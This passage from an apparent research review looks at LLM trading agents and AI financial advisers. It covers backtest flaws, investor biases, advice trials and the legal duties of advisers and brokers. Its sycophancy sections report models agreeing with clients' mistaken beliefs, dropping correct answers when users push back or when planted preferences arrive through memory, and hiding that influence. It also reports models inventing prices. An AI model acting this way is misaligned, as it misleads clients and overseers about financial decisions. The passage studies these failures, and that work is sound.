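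Wang also found that all the models that traded regularly tended to sell the shares furthest below their highest price of the past year. Like Garcia's simulated agents, they seem to favour cutting losses. But a share can be well below its high and still be worth more than the agent paid, so this doesn't test for the disposition effect. The prompts show each position's gain or loss, so they could be used to test for it properly.

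TradeArena (Xue 2026, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*) keeps the fullest record of how an agent reaches a trade. It saves the model's inputs and plan, how a separate risk check changed that plan, and what the simulated broker did. In one experiment, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models made weekly decisions about a US stock index, bitcoin and ether, and received true, false or no feedback about risk. True feedback helped some models, but false or missing feedback was sometimes followed by higher short-term returns.

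TradeArena counts orders and changes in holdings, but these counts may not show why an agent takes more risk after gains. One of its ready-made strategies cuts exposure after recent falls and raises it slightly after steady gains, so an analyst who saw only the trades could mistake that rule for a house-money effect.

| Benchmark | Trading volume | Gains and losses | Risk after gains |
|---|---|---|---|
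| KTD-Fin | Annual turnover | Appear in some reasons for selling; no PGR or PLR in the panel | Cash share and concentration, not split by past results |
| rta-bench-1 | Turnover | Each position's gain or loss is in the prompt | Daily share in stocks |
| TradeArena | Orders and turnover events | Portfolio saved at each step | Reactions to risk reports |

### Knowing the future

A simple date error can cause look-ahead leakage in a backtest. American shares stop regular trading at 16:00 New York time. If a headline appears at 16:05 and the software files it under that day, a simulated agent can trade on it at the 16:00 price.

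Wang measured the effect with a rule that buys after good company news and sells short (bets on a fall) after bad news. The rule earned 32 basis points per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 6.7 basis points when it had to wait for publication and trade at the next opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the market closed.

A model can also recall past price movements. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, whether particular shares had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always naming the more common direction.

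Memorized prices can make good trades look like the disposition effect. Suppose an agent bought shares of two stocks at $100 each. The first now trades at $115, and the model has memorized that it later fell to $80. The second trades at $85, and the model has memorized that it later recovered to $110. Selling the first and keeping the second raises the agent's profit and also its apparent disposition effect. Memorized prices can also hide the disposition effect, if the agent uses them to sell losing shares before they fall further.

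*Profit Mirage*, a 2025 paper, found that the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after their training data ended, according to the finance professor Sury in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Some of that drop could be due to different market conditions in the later periods, rather than to the agents no longer being able to rely on memory.

### Choosing companies that survived

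Backtests often use companies that are large or famous today, which leaves out those that failed. Suppose an agent holds equal amounts of ten stocks that have fallen in price, and keeps them all. Nine then rise by 20% and the tenth company goes bankrupt, for an average gain of 8%. A test that left out the bankrupt company would show a gain of 20%, so holding on to losing stocks would look much safer than it was.

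The same flaw can make an agent seem to sell too early. Wang found that the shares his agents sold went on to beat the S&P 500 by an average of 0.32% over the next five trading days, and concluded that the agents tended to sell too soon. But his list consists of 56 companies that are large today. Held in equal amounts, they gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the index gained 17.2%. Across the three periods, they beat the fund by about 0.15% to 0.2% every five days. If the sales were spread evenly over those periods, the list of companies could therefore account for about half the apparent mistake.

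### Leaving out the costs

A backtest that ignores trading costs can make a frequent trader look skilled. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a fixed trading rule that stands in for a cautious LLM agent. It compares trading ten large American stocks by that rule with holding the same stocks throughout.

| Cost per dollar traded | Trading rule | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
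| None | +147.1% | +120.0% |
| 10 basis points | +130.7% | +120.0% |
| 25 basis points | +108.1% | +120.0% |

The rule and holding would perform equally well at a cost of about 17 basis points. A study that left out costs would make the rule look better, but a customer who paid 25 basis points would have done better by holding.

The price at which a trade goes through also matters. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that many studies assume every order fills completely at the closing price. It tests twelve strategies on the same prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders fill, because a change in those assumptions may barely affect a strategy that trades rarely but ruin one that trades often.

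### Picking the best of many tries

In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so one run per model isn't enough to rank most of them.

When researchers try many settings, this variation can make one look successful by chance. Xu and colleagues give the example of testing four prompts with three memory settings. Running each of the 12 combinations five times produces 60 runs. If all 12 were equally good and their results varied as much as Wang's, the combination with the best five-run average would beat the overall average by about 3.4 points through luck alone, and the best single run would beat it by nearly 11. FinMem's designers chose its risk setting based on returns during the test itself.

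The same problem affects tests for investor mistakes. If researchers check ten models for three mistakes at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect one or two positive results even if no model makes any of these mistakes.

### What became of the early claims

Li and colleagues built a backtesting framework called FINSABER to check whether early successes would last. They first repeated FinMem's original test on Tesla shares, which fell 20.5% over the period. FinMem's reported return was 61.8%, but the reruns returned 19.9% with GPT-4o mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. FinMem is older than both models, so the change of model may explain part of the gap. Both reruns still beat holding Tesla shares, but in the Netflix test both did worse than holding the shares.

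They then extended the test to 2004–2024 and chose stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the market. In one version, they picked five stocks at random for each period, 91 in all. Holding them earned 6.7% a year, while FinAgent, another early LLM system, earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. When they picked stocks that had recently done well, FinAgent earned more than holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but its return was much lower relative to the risk it took.

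These results probably overstate the LLMs' performance, because the models may have memorized some of what happened in those 20 years. Li and colleagues also conclude that the systems were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The newer models in Wang's benchmark were cautious in both. They kept about half their money in cash and lost less than the market in 2022.

Because FINSABER trades each stock separately, it has the same blind spot as FinMem for the disposition effect.

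Audits of the wider literature suggest that few studies could detect overtrading. Yao and Zheng reviewed 30 studies and found that only 14 gave usable information on costs or turnover, while 26 gave at least partial information on when orders traded.

Xu and colleagues applied stricter standards to 18 studies. None fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs or the selection of settings. Xu and colleagues write that four studies reported results for distinct market periods, but their table lists six. They chose the 18 studies to compare different designs, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

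*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that reported alpha does not show that an agent is ready for real money. Xu and colleagues cite its rerun of TradingAgents on five stocks over a year, in which the Sharpe ratio (the return above cash divided by its volatility) was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. According to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* on the blog harbourfrontquant, Ye and colleagues recommend that LLMs only extract information from news and company filings, while separate systems make the forecasts, set the size of each position and place the orders. This division would also make mistakes easier to trace, because each part would leave its own output.

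### Profit without the model

Even a careful estimate of profit is too imprecise to detect mistakes the size of those retail investors make. One run in Wang's benchmark covers about a year, and its alpha typically has a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. In Barber and Odean's data, the American households that traded most trailed the market by 6.5 points a year, and the average household trailed it by 1.5. With that much noise, a shortfall of 6.5 points a year would take nearly five years to become statistically significant, and a shortfall of 1.5 points would take about 88 years.

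A profitable record may not come from the model. The paper-trading account described by Jia and colleagues beat an index fund by 20 percentage points while running on fallback rules, which bought the ten or so stocks that had recently risen most. At one point the account was down 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the index fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

Those rules also replaced shares that fell in the rankings. The trading log might therefore look like that of an investor who keeps winners and sells losers, even though no language model chose any of the trades.

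Jia and colleagues replayed the period to test the model's contribution separately. The version without the model and the two versions with it all returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. In one of the two versions with the model, the model decided how much cash to hold and chose 5% on nearly every date. A fixed rule to hold 5% in cash did about as well.

The replays are less reliable than the account's own record. Over the dates both cover, the original replay's return was 25.8 percentage points higher than the real account's, partly because the replay didn't reproduce a period when orders failed to fill.

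### What to record

A benchmark for investor mistakes would need to save some information that a table of returns leaves out.

| Mistake | What to save | What to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Trading too much | Size, price and cost of every trade; holdings at the start of each month | Turnover, return before and after costs, and the return from leaving the holdings alone |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | Purchase price and current price of every holding whenever the agent sells something | PGR and PLR |
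| Taking more risk after gains | Deposits, past gains and losses (settled or on paper), leverage and volatility | Risk taken after gains, losses and even results |

The log should also contain the full prompt, the user's settings and the model's version, as the behavior of Wang's agents shows. On average, they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020 and 14% at its low in March. Falling prices alone would have reduced that share only to about 60%, so the agents had sold heavily.

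This could be a reaction to losing money, or to the market readings and a label such as "risk-off" that the prompts also contained. In a separate experiment, Wang added a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets, which cut a GPT-5.6 Luna agent's stock allocation by 30 percentage points.

For each order, the log needs to record both what the model asked for and what the software did. If a risk check cuts every large order, the completed trades will make a reckless model look careful. The log should also record whether the model or a fallback made each decision, as Jia and colleagues' system now does.

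### How many sales are enough?

Odean's investors realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses, a gap of five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% significance level, a benchmark needs roughly this many gains, and the same number of losses:

*n* = 7.84 × [PGR × (1 − PGR) + PLR × (1 − PLR)] ÷ (PGR − PLR)²

The answer is about 670 of each, or 1,350 in total. Each holding counts once on every day the agent sells something, whether or not it sells that holding. An account with ten stocks, five of them at a gain, would need about 135 selling days. An agent that trades once a week would need about 2.6 years, even if it sold something every week.

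The sample actually needs to be larger, because results from the same days are related. If this widened the margins of error 2.5 times, as it did for DXRG's fleet, the required sample would grow about sixfold (2.5²), to roughly 8,400.

No single run in Wang's benchmark has close to enough observations, but the 91 runs together might. They contain 4,394 weekly decisions. If the agents held five stocks on average and sold something in half of those weeks, there would be about 11,000 observations. These would fall on only about 144 dates, so the analysis would have to treat observations from the same date as related.

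For an agent that trades one stock at a time, researchers can instead compare its chance of selling on days when it has a gain with its chance on days when it has a loss. Detecting a gap like the one Chen and Ren found in China (2.3 percentage points, with an average chance of selling of 3.4%) would take about 970 days of each kind, even if every day were independent. FinMem's original test had at most about 640 days across all five stocks.

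A log of this size could show that agents sell winners more readily than losers, but not whether the purchase price is the reason. If the log includes the full prompts, researchers can test for the cause by rerunning a few hundred of the saved decisions with the purchase prices or the account's history swapped, as described earlier.

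## Does AI financial advice correct a client's mistakes or reinforce them?

Trials with people suggest that chatbots can correct financial mistakes when their developers instruct them to, but can make some people more convinced of a mistake without such instructions. A client who wants to keep a losing share will usually tell an adviser why, and an LLM adviser reads that explanation as part of its prompt. The model may then adopt the client's reasoning, or it may give good advice that the client ignores.

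### A robo-adviser that ignored the purchase price

The best evidence from real accounts is about older, rule-based software. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that an Indian broker introduced in July 2015. It took the shares a client already owned, plus up to 15 heavily traded ones, and calculated the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio. The client could then place all the necessary trades with one click.

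The detailed figures come from an earlier working paper, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018). Clients who had owned only one or two stocks roughly doubled the number they held, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who already owned more than ten stocks traded more and paid higher fees, but their returns did not improve. The tool helped the people who most needed to diversify, but it may have encouraged others to overtrade.

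The disposition effect fell by about 30% after clients used the tool. The proportion of gains realised had exceeded the proportion of losses realised by about 2 percentage points, and this gap narrowed by about 0.6 points. Clients had shown little tendency to buy shares that had just risen, so the tool had little to correct there. Shares had gone up on an average of 2.45 of the five days before a purchase, about what chance would produce, and that figure fell by only 0.03.

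Clients may have learned to sell their losers, or they may just have followed the tool's advice. The median client used it once. The tool doesn't use purchase prices in its calculation, and D'Acunto and colleagues note that it probably favoured shares that had risen a lot in previous years. Anyone who followed it would therefore tend to keep winners, whatever they had learned.

The researchers also tried to rule out that clients had already decided to change their habits before using the tool. The broker's human advisers phoned clients to promote it, so the researchers compared clients who used it during the call with clients who didn't answer. The disposition effect fell in this comparison too, but there was no longer an average drop in volatility. However, the clients who used the tool had agreed to try it as well as answering the phone, so they may have been readier to rebalance anyway.

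These results may not carry over to LLMs. Clients could not tell the Indian tool that they were sure a share would recover, but they can tell an LLM this along with the figures. Zheng's experiment with irrelevant pictures is some evidence that such material can affect an LLM's choices. Clients can also keep arguing until the LLM changes its answer.

### Trials in which people consulted a chatbot

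The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested whether an LLM's help makes people less biased. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no LLM, a second could use one, a third had to send it at least one message before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that encouraged them to reflect and didn't give answers. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

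In each scenario, half the participants saw a detail that should make little or no difference. The table shows how much that detail changed their answers.

| Bias | Detail that varied | Effect without the LLM | Effect when people had to consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Having paid $300 or $30 for a room before a better one became available free | 29 percentage points | 16 percentage points |
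| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi route that is usually the more reliable one had just made a passenger late | 32 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Anchoring | Seeing the number 50,000 or 100 before estimating daily births in the US | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

None of the scenarios involved investing, but two resemble investor mistakes. Someone who sticks with the hotel room because they have paid for it reasons much like an investor who won't sell below the purchase price. Someone who abandons the better route after one bad trip judges a decision by its latest result, as people do when they switch to last year's best fund.

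The advice backfired in a fourth scenario, about magazine subscriptions. Marketers sometimes add a "decoy", an option clearly worse than the one they want to sell, to make that one look like a bargain. The decoy worked on people who had to consult the LLM, but not on those without it. In BIT's own trials, the chatbot could explain the trick correctly and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

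Direct advice generally worked better than encouragement to reflect, which didn't significantly reduce the sunk-cost effect. Uneven dropout makes all these comparisons less certain: 94% of people who started without the LLM finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those given the reflective version. If impatient people left, those who remained may have been less biased to begin with.

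The benefit also seems to have ended with the conversation. BIT later gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy scenarios without the LLM, and the groups did equally well. *Strategic Complexity and Behavioral Distortion* (2025), a theoretical paper without data, predicts that LLM users will nevertheless feel more capable of complex trading.

Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested financial beliefs directly. They asked people how strongly they agreed with common misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and then assigned them to one of four groups:

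- People who talked to a chatbot with instructions to correct the misconception moved about 49 points away from it, compared with people who did an unrelated task.
- People whose chatbot had instructions only to discuss the misconception showed no clear change on average.
- People who wrote down their own reasons for the belief, without a chatbot, also showed no clear change on average.
- The last group did the unrelated task.

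Discussing a misconception with a chatbot strengthened some people's belief in it. Agreement rose by at least five points for 27.6% of people who only discussed their misconception with a chatbot, compared with 10.8% of those who did an unrelated task. Since average agreement barely changed, the discussion must have reduced other people's agreement.

One possible reason is that the chatbot sometimes agreed with them. When GPT-4o rated ten common misconceptions five times each, it agreed with several on average, and its answers to the same statement sometimes ranged from agreement to disagreement. A general chatbot may therefore correct a client's mistaken belief in one conversation and endorse it in another.

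In a separate experiment, the correcting chatbot shifted beliefs by 54 points when its arguments matched the person's financial knowledge, and by about half as much when they were too simple. Corrections in the first of the three studies were still visible ten days later. All of the studies measured what people said they believed, not whether they traded differently.

### How much of the advice people follow

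The task in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) was closer to a real investment decision. In it, 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, an aggressive one from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, and could revise their choice.

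About 37% of the difference between the recommendations showed up in the final portfolios. If one model advises putting 70% into risky products and another advises 30%, the first model's clients would end up with about 15 percentage points more in risky products. Four in five participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of those moved towards the advice, but on average they went only about halfway. Adding a short explanation made no clear difference.

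The choice of model thus changed how much risk people took, without a detectable difference in return relative to that risk. Every participant received AI advice, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. The results suggest that clients can weaken the effect of good advice as well as bad. Participants who wrongly thought their first portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect made changes as large as everyone else's, but followed the AI's direction less.

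### Eager clients and obliging models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. RLHF may encourage it, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A sycophantic adviser would be most dangerous to clients who have already convinced themselves to make a mistake.

Models have resisted pressure from enthusiastic clients rather well on investment fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models as advisers in 3,360 conversations about twelve investments, from index funds to obvious frauds. Some clients asked neutrally and others were already enthusiastic. The average fraud warning scored 4.57 out of 5 for neutral clients and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones. None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment in its first reply, whereas 13–14% of laypeople playing the adviser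 did.

When the client pushed back repeatedly, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points on average, while those from Claude and Gemini grew slightly stronger. The models also endorsed sound, low-risk options, such as a fund tracking the S&P 500, less often than people did (44% of the time, compared with 78%). An adviser that often fails to endorse an index fund might keep a nervous client out of the market altogether.

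Fraud is an easy case, because a promise of 40% a year with no risk is plainly false. Whether to keep a share that has fallen is more debatable, so a model can more easily agree with the client. Published sycophancy tests in finance have concentrated on fraud and on factual questions about companies, so there is little direct evidence on how models respond to clients who want to buy a share because it has risen or keep one that has lost money.

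In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested models on the factual questions, which they had to answer from company filings. In some runs, the user rejected the model's answer and proposed a wrong one. In others, the prompt or a memory tool supplied invented details about the user's preferences and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set of questions.

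| Model | No pressure | User proposes a wrong answer | Misleading preferences in the prompt | Misleading preferences from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 kept its answer when a user openly challenged it but often went along with a hint about what the user would like. In 90% of the cases where it gave a wrong answer after reading preferences from memory, it didn't acknowledge their influence, so a client would have no way of noticing. Using a second model to remove the misleading preferences raised GPT-5.2's score from 49% to 67%.

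The researchers wrote these preferences to mislead, so ordinary client notes should do less damage. Unlike the answer to a factual question, financial advice should also depend on some of the client's preferences. A client who needs the money next year should get different advice from one who is saving for retirement. But a client's conviction that a share will recover is a forecast, and a good adviser would ask for evidence before acting on it.

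### What the model brings to the conversation

An adviser that never flatters the client can still be biased. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American companies. It repeated each question ten times and scored how consistently the model picked one side, from 0 for an even split to 1 for ten identical answers.

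DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. This is better evidence that models have firmer opinions about famous companies than of the preference for large companies that Lee and colleagues infer, because the score ignores direction. A model that always answered "sell" would also score 1. Ten answers chosen by coin toss would score about 0.25 on average, so GPT-4.1's scores of 0.40 to 0.43 indicate fairly weak opinions.

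In another test, the researchers set an argument that a recent price trend would continue against an argument that it would reverse. All six models leaned towards reversal, four of them by a statistically significant margin. That leaning would help restrain a client who wants to chase a rise, but it would also incline the model to agree with a client who is waiting for a losing share to bounce back, even if the model had no general tendency to agree with clients.

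The models also often kept the answer they already favoured when the evidence against it was stronger. When the arguments for the favoured side predicted a 5% move and the opposing arguments predicted 15%, most models changed their answer less than 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a reasoning model could compare the percentages, so newer advisers may change their answers more often.

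Models can also pick up bias from the documents they read. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies, of which 72% were bullish and only 0.3% bearish. Models read the reports with and without the opening sentence that gave the analyst's rating, then gave their own. GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when it saw the rating and 87.4% when it didn't. Models also shifted towards false ratings when shown them.

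Agreeing with the analysts did not make the models accurate. When the models could see the analysts' ratings, both models and analysts matched the shares' later performance only about 33% of the time. Because of how the researchers sorted the results, answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports raised some models' scores by 2 to 4 points. Most of the analysts' optimism reached the models through the body of the report, so hiding the headline rating would not protect a client from it.

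LLMs concentrate their recommendations on a few products when a request is open-ended. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 16,200 different prompts. It measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every product receives the same amount and approaches 1 when a few products receive nearly everything. The index averaged 0.95 for shares, with Apple and Microsoft among the favourites. Prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

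The harm depends on what the client buys. A high Gini index doesn't by itself show that the advice is bad, because an index fund also puts far more money into the largest companies than into the smallest. But the fund holds hundreds of companies, whereas a client who buys only the top three stocks on a chatbot's list holds too few, which is the mistake the Indian robo-adviser corrected.

LLMs seem to give answers of little value to simple questions about which shares to buy. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper by two staff members of Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tests the scores that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave the 35 shares in Spain's main index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. It simulates buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

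With a simple prompt, the average portfolio beat the index by 0.35% a month, which could easily be chance. A prompt that specified which financial measures to use raised this to 2.24%, and having a person check and correct the model's work raised it to 3.04%. The test lasted only ten months. This checking also did not improve the share of correct predictions, which was 57.9% before and 57.1% after.

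The list of errors is more useful to a client than the returns. Models confused the travel technology company Amadeus with a German firm of a similar name, invented prices, and treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign, when it usually means a share is cheap. Sometimes a model flagged its own error but kept using the wrong number. The clients who most need advice probably lack the financial training to catch these mistakes.

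### A second opinion from another model

Asking a second chatbot the same question would have told a cautious client almost nothing new in Zhang's daily records for 24 American shares. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek almost always agreed on "buy", even after the market had fallen. In calm markets, they agreed on "buy" in 97.0% of the cases where all three gave a buy or sell call on the same share.

Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, where 0 means that the models err independently and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent advisers:

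3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

Following the majority of the three advisers was therefore about as accurate as following one. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, while the majority of three equally accurate but independent advisers would have been right 64.9% of the time. Agreement among all three would have given a client no good reason to feel more confident.

The correlation doesn't show that the models reasoned alike. Three advisers who always say "buy" will all be right when a share rises and all be wrong when it falls, whatever their reasons. Zhang also leaves out "hold" answers. Claude made 1,109 buy or sell calls and Gemini only 685, so Gemini made no such call in at least 38% of the cases where Claude did. Those cases could have been useful to a client, especially if Claude said "buy" and Gemini said "hold".

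The sample is also limited. One author chose the shares, mostly in technology companies, and the records cover nine months with one large sell-off. Models might disagree more about small companies or bonds. Within this sample, unanimous "buy" calls were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these shares rose in general, so the shared optimism had some value, but it gave clients very little warning of when to sell.

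### One losing share, three possible replies

Suppose a client has a $20,000 account that includes 100 shares of one company, bought at $100 each. The price is now $70, so the holding is worth $7,000, or 35% of the account. The client tells an AI adviser that the price is sure to recover and asks whether to invest another $3,000 in the stock to lower the average purchase price.

A sycophantic reply would praise the client's patience, point out that good companies often recover, and calculate that buying more would lower the average price to $91. The arithmetic is correct, which makes the reply more persuasive. But half the account would then be in one company, and a further 30% fall would cost $3,000 instead of $2,100.

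A blunt adviser might tell the client to sell at once because the share is down 30%. This advice also relies on the purchase price, though it sounds more disciplined. If the client had bought the same share at $50, there would be no loss, and the adviser's reason for selling would disappear.

A better reply would explain that the price the client paid has no effect on what the share does next, and that 35% is a lot to have in one company. It would include questions about whether the client would spend $7,000 on this share today, when they will need the money, and whether a sale would affect their tax. It would then recommend a specific step, since direct advice worked better in BIT's trials than prompts to reflect. One such step could be cutting the holding to $2,000, so that another 30% fall would cost $600.

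The client may answer that everyone on an investing forum expects a rebound. The adviser should ask what the forum's members know that isn't already reflected in the market price, and keep its recommendation unless the client produces a relevant new fact. A change in the client's circumstances would be a good reason to revise the recommendation, and suitability rules require licensed advisers to consider those circumstances.

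Developers could test for this by sending the adviser the same account details many times and changing only whether the client is eager to keep the share, eager to sell it, or neutral. If the adviser suggests keeping 10% of the account in the share for a neutral client and 25% for one eager to keep it, the client's eagerness has raised the recommendation by 15 percentage points. Clients who followed the advice as closely as Choi and colleagues' pension savers would end up with about 5.6 percentage points more of their account in the losing share.

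## What legal duties apply when an AI system advises or trades?

Whether anyone has a legal duty to stop an LLM from overtrading or gambling with a customer's money depends mostly on who the law treats as making the decision to trade. Firms' duties are greatest when they manage a client's money or give personal advice, and least when they only carry out a customer's own orders. When a user connects an agent to a brokerage account, its trades usually count as the user's own orders, even if the user chose none of them.

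### Advisers, brokers and publishers in the United States

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is a fiduciary who must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) describes both duties. Care includes giving suitable advice, seeking good execution when the adviser chooses the broker, and monitoring the account. The adviser must ask a retail client about their finances, experience and goals, and look into an investment before recommending it. Loyalty means the adviser can't put its own interests first, and must eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

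A contract can narrow these duties but can't remove them. An adviser that charges a regular fee to manage a portfolio must keep monitoring it, while one that sells a single financial plan usually doesn't have to. These duties apply to robo-advisers too. Under one of the Act's antifraud provisions, the SEC can establish a violation by proving negligence rather than bad intent.

Brokers come under a separate rule, *Regulation best interest* (eCFR), which requires them to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade, a strategy or an account. They also need a reasonable basis to believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each trade looks sensible by itself.

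Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. According to staff guidance in the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020), which is not legally binding, the rule doesn't cover a trade in a self-directed account that the broker didn't recommend, but it does cover a recommendation to open such an account. Whether a message counts as a recommendation depends partly on whether the customer could reasonably see it as a "call to action", which is more likely if the broker tailored it to them.

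The Advisers Act exempts publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this exemption to the newsletters of Christopher Lowe, whom the SEC had barred from working with investment advisers. The newsletters gave every reader the same advice, whereas the Act covers people who "provide personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Three justices thought that Lowe was an adviser, but that stopping him from publishing would violate the First Amendment.

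The exemption discussed in *Lowe* may not cover all of a general chatbot's answers. A chatbot's explanation of bond funds resembles a newsletter, but its reply to a 62-year-old who lists her savings and asks which shares to sell is advice for one person. The Court also noted that the exemption doesn't cover occasional bulletins issued in response to market events, and many people presumably ask a chatbot about a share because its price has just moved. A chatbot's maker can argue that it isn't in the business of advising on securities, since subscribers pay for help with everything from recipes to computer code. It could also rely on the First Amendment.

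LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at the American firm Husch Blackwell, says it is unsettled whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades gives "investment advice" under the Act. If it does, the legal adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. An agent's developer would find it harder than a newsletter publisher to rely on *Lowe*, because the Court noted that Lowe had no authority over his subscribers' accounts.

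### The European Union and Britain

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, sets three levels of protection:

- A firm that gives personal advice or manages a portfolio must check that each recommendation or trade is suitable for the client's knowledge, finances, aims and tolerance for risk.
- A firm that only handles orders for complex products, such as leveraged derivatives, must check that they are appropriate, meaning that the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If not, the firm has to warn the client, who can usually go ahead anyway.
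- For simple products such as listed shares, a firm can carry out an order placed on the client's initiative without either check.

The detailed rules explicitly make a firm fully responsible for checking suitability when it uses an automated system to give advice or manage portfolios. The firm must also be able to show that the benefits of switching a client from one investment to another exceed the costs, a requirement directly relevant to overtrading. The appropriateness test concerns the client's own knowledge, so using an expert agent presumably wouldn't make a complex product appropriate for a client who doesn't understand it.

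Britain kept much of this system after leaving the EU. A British firm gives regulated advice when it recommends a particular investment as suitable for a particular person, while general information counts as guidance. Davies (2026), in *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, says an AI that explains an ISA, a tax-free savings account, is only giving information. He warns that increasingly autonomous AI can move quickly from informing people to recommending an action and carrying it out.

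Since April 2026, British firms with the right permission have also been able to offer "targeted support", which lies between guidance and full advice. The firm defines a group of customers with similar circumstances, such as people with large cash savings and no investments, and prepares one suggestion for the whole group. An LLM could deliver that suggestion, but if it then adapted the suggestion to a customer's whole situation, it could be giving regulated advice.

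Britain's Consumer Duty covers more than the American rule for brokers because it applies even when a firm makes no recommendation. In force since July 2023, it requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. If a British broker's records showed that frequent trading by connected agents was draining customers' accounts, the broker would find it hard to argue that it had no responsibility. The duty doesn't guarantee customers against losses, and they can't sue over a breach, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free scheme for resolving disputes with financial firms.

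### Who owes a duty over the trades?

The table applies these rules to the four main uses of LLMs.

| Use | Who owes the customer a duty of care over the choice of trades | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Probably no one, unless a court or regulator treats its maker as an adviser | – |
| Licensed adviser's AI | The licensed firm | Suitable advice; monitoring if the service is ongoing |
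| User's own agent in a self-directed account | Usually no one | – |
| Discretionary management | The firm that manages the account | Every trade, and continuing supervision |

Coinbase Advisor belongs in the second row because the company behind it provides advisory services, not brokerage, according to Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026). American firms must give this summary to retail clients. DIGIT, a technology news site, contrasts the product with most chatbots, whose makers tell users not to treat the answers as professional advice.

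The gap is widest in the third row. Robinhood describes its agentic account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". The broker still has duties when it handles orders, but no general duty to ask whether they are wise. The model's maker has usually agreed only to supply software, not to manage an investment account. So the user is legally responsible for decisions they may have handed over because they didn't feel able to make them.

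Robinhood's in-app agent is harder to classify. In the contract for employees who tested it, Robinhood says the agent is not an investment adviser, its output comes from another company's model, and it carries out strategies the user has set. But Robinhood supplies the tools, the memory and the choice of models. Suppose the agent tells a customer, "Your largest holding has fallen 8%. Shall I sell half?" That message is tailored to one person and is hard to read as anything but a call to action. A disclaimer wouldn't settle the matter, because customers can't waive Regulation Best Interest.

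A second problem is that if the customer switches off approvals, the broker may be trading at its own discretion. Regulators treat each discretionary trade as one the broker has recommended. Brokers are exempt from the Advisers Act only for advice that is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business, and in the SEC's view unlimited discretion over an account doesn't qualify. Robinhood's best argument is that the customer sets the strategy. This is convincing if the customer told the agent to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls 2%, but much less so if the customer only told it to make money.

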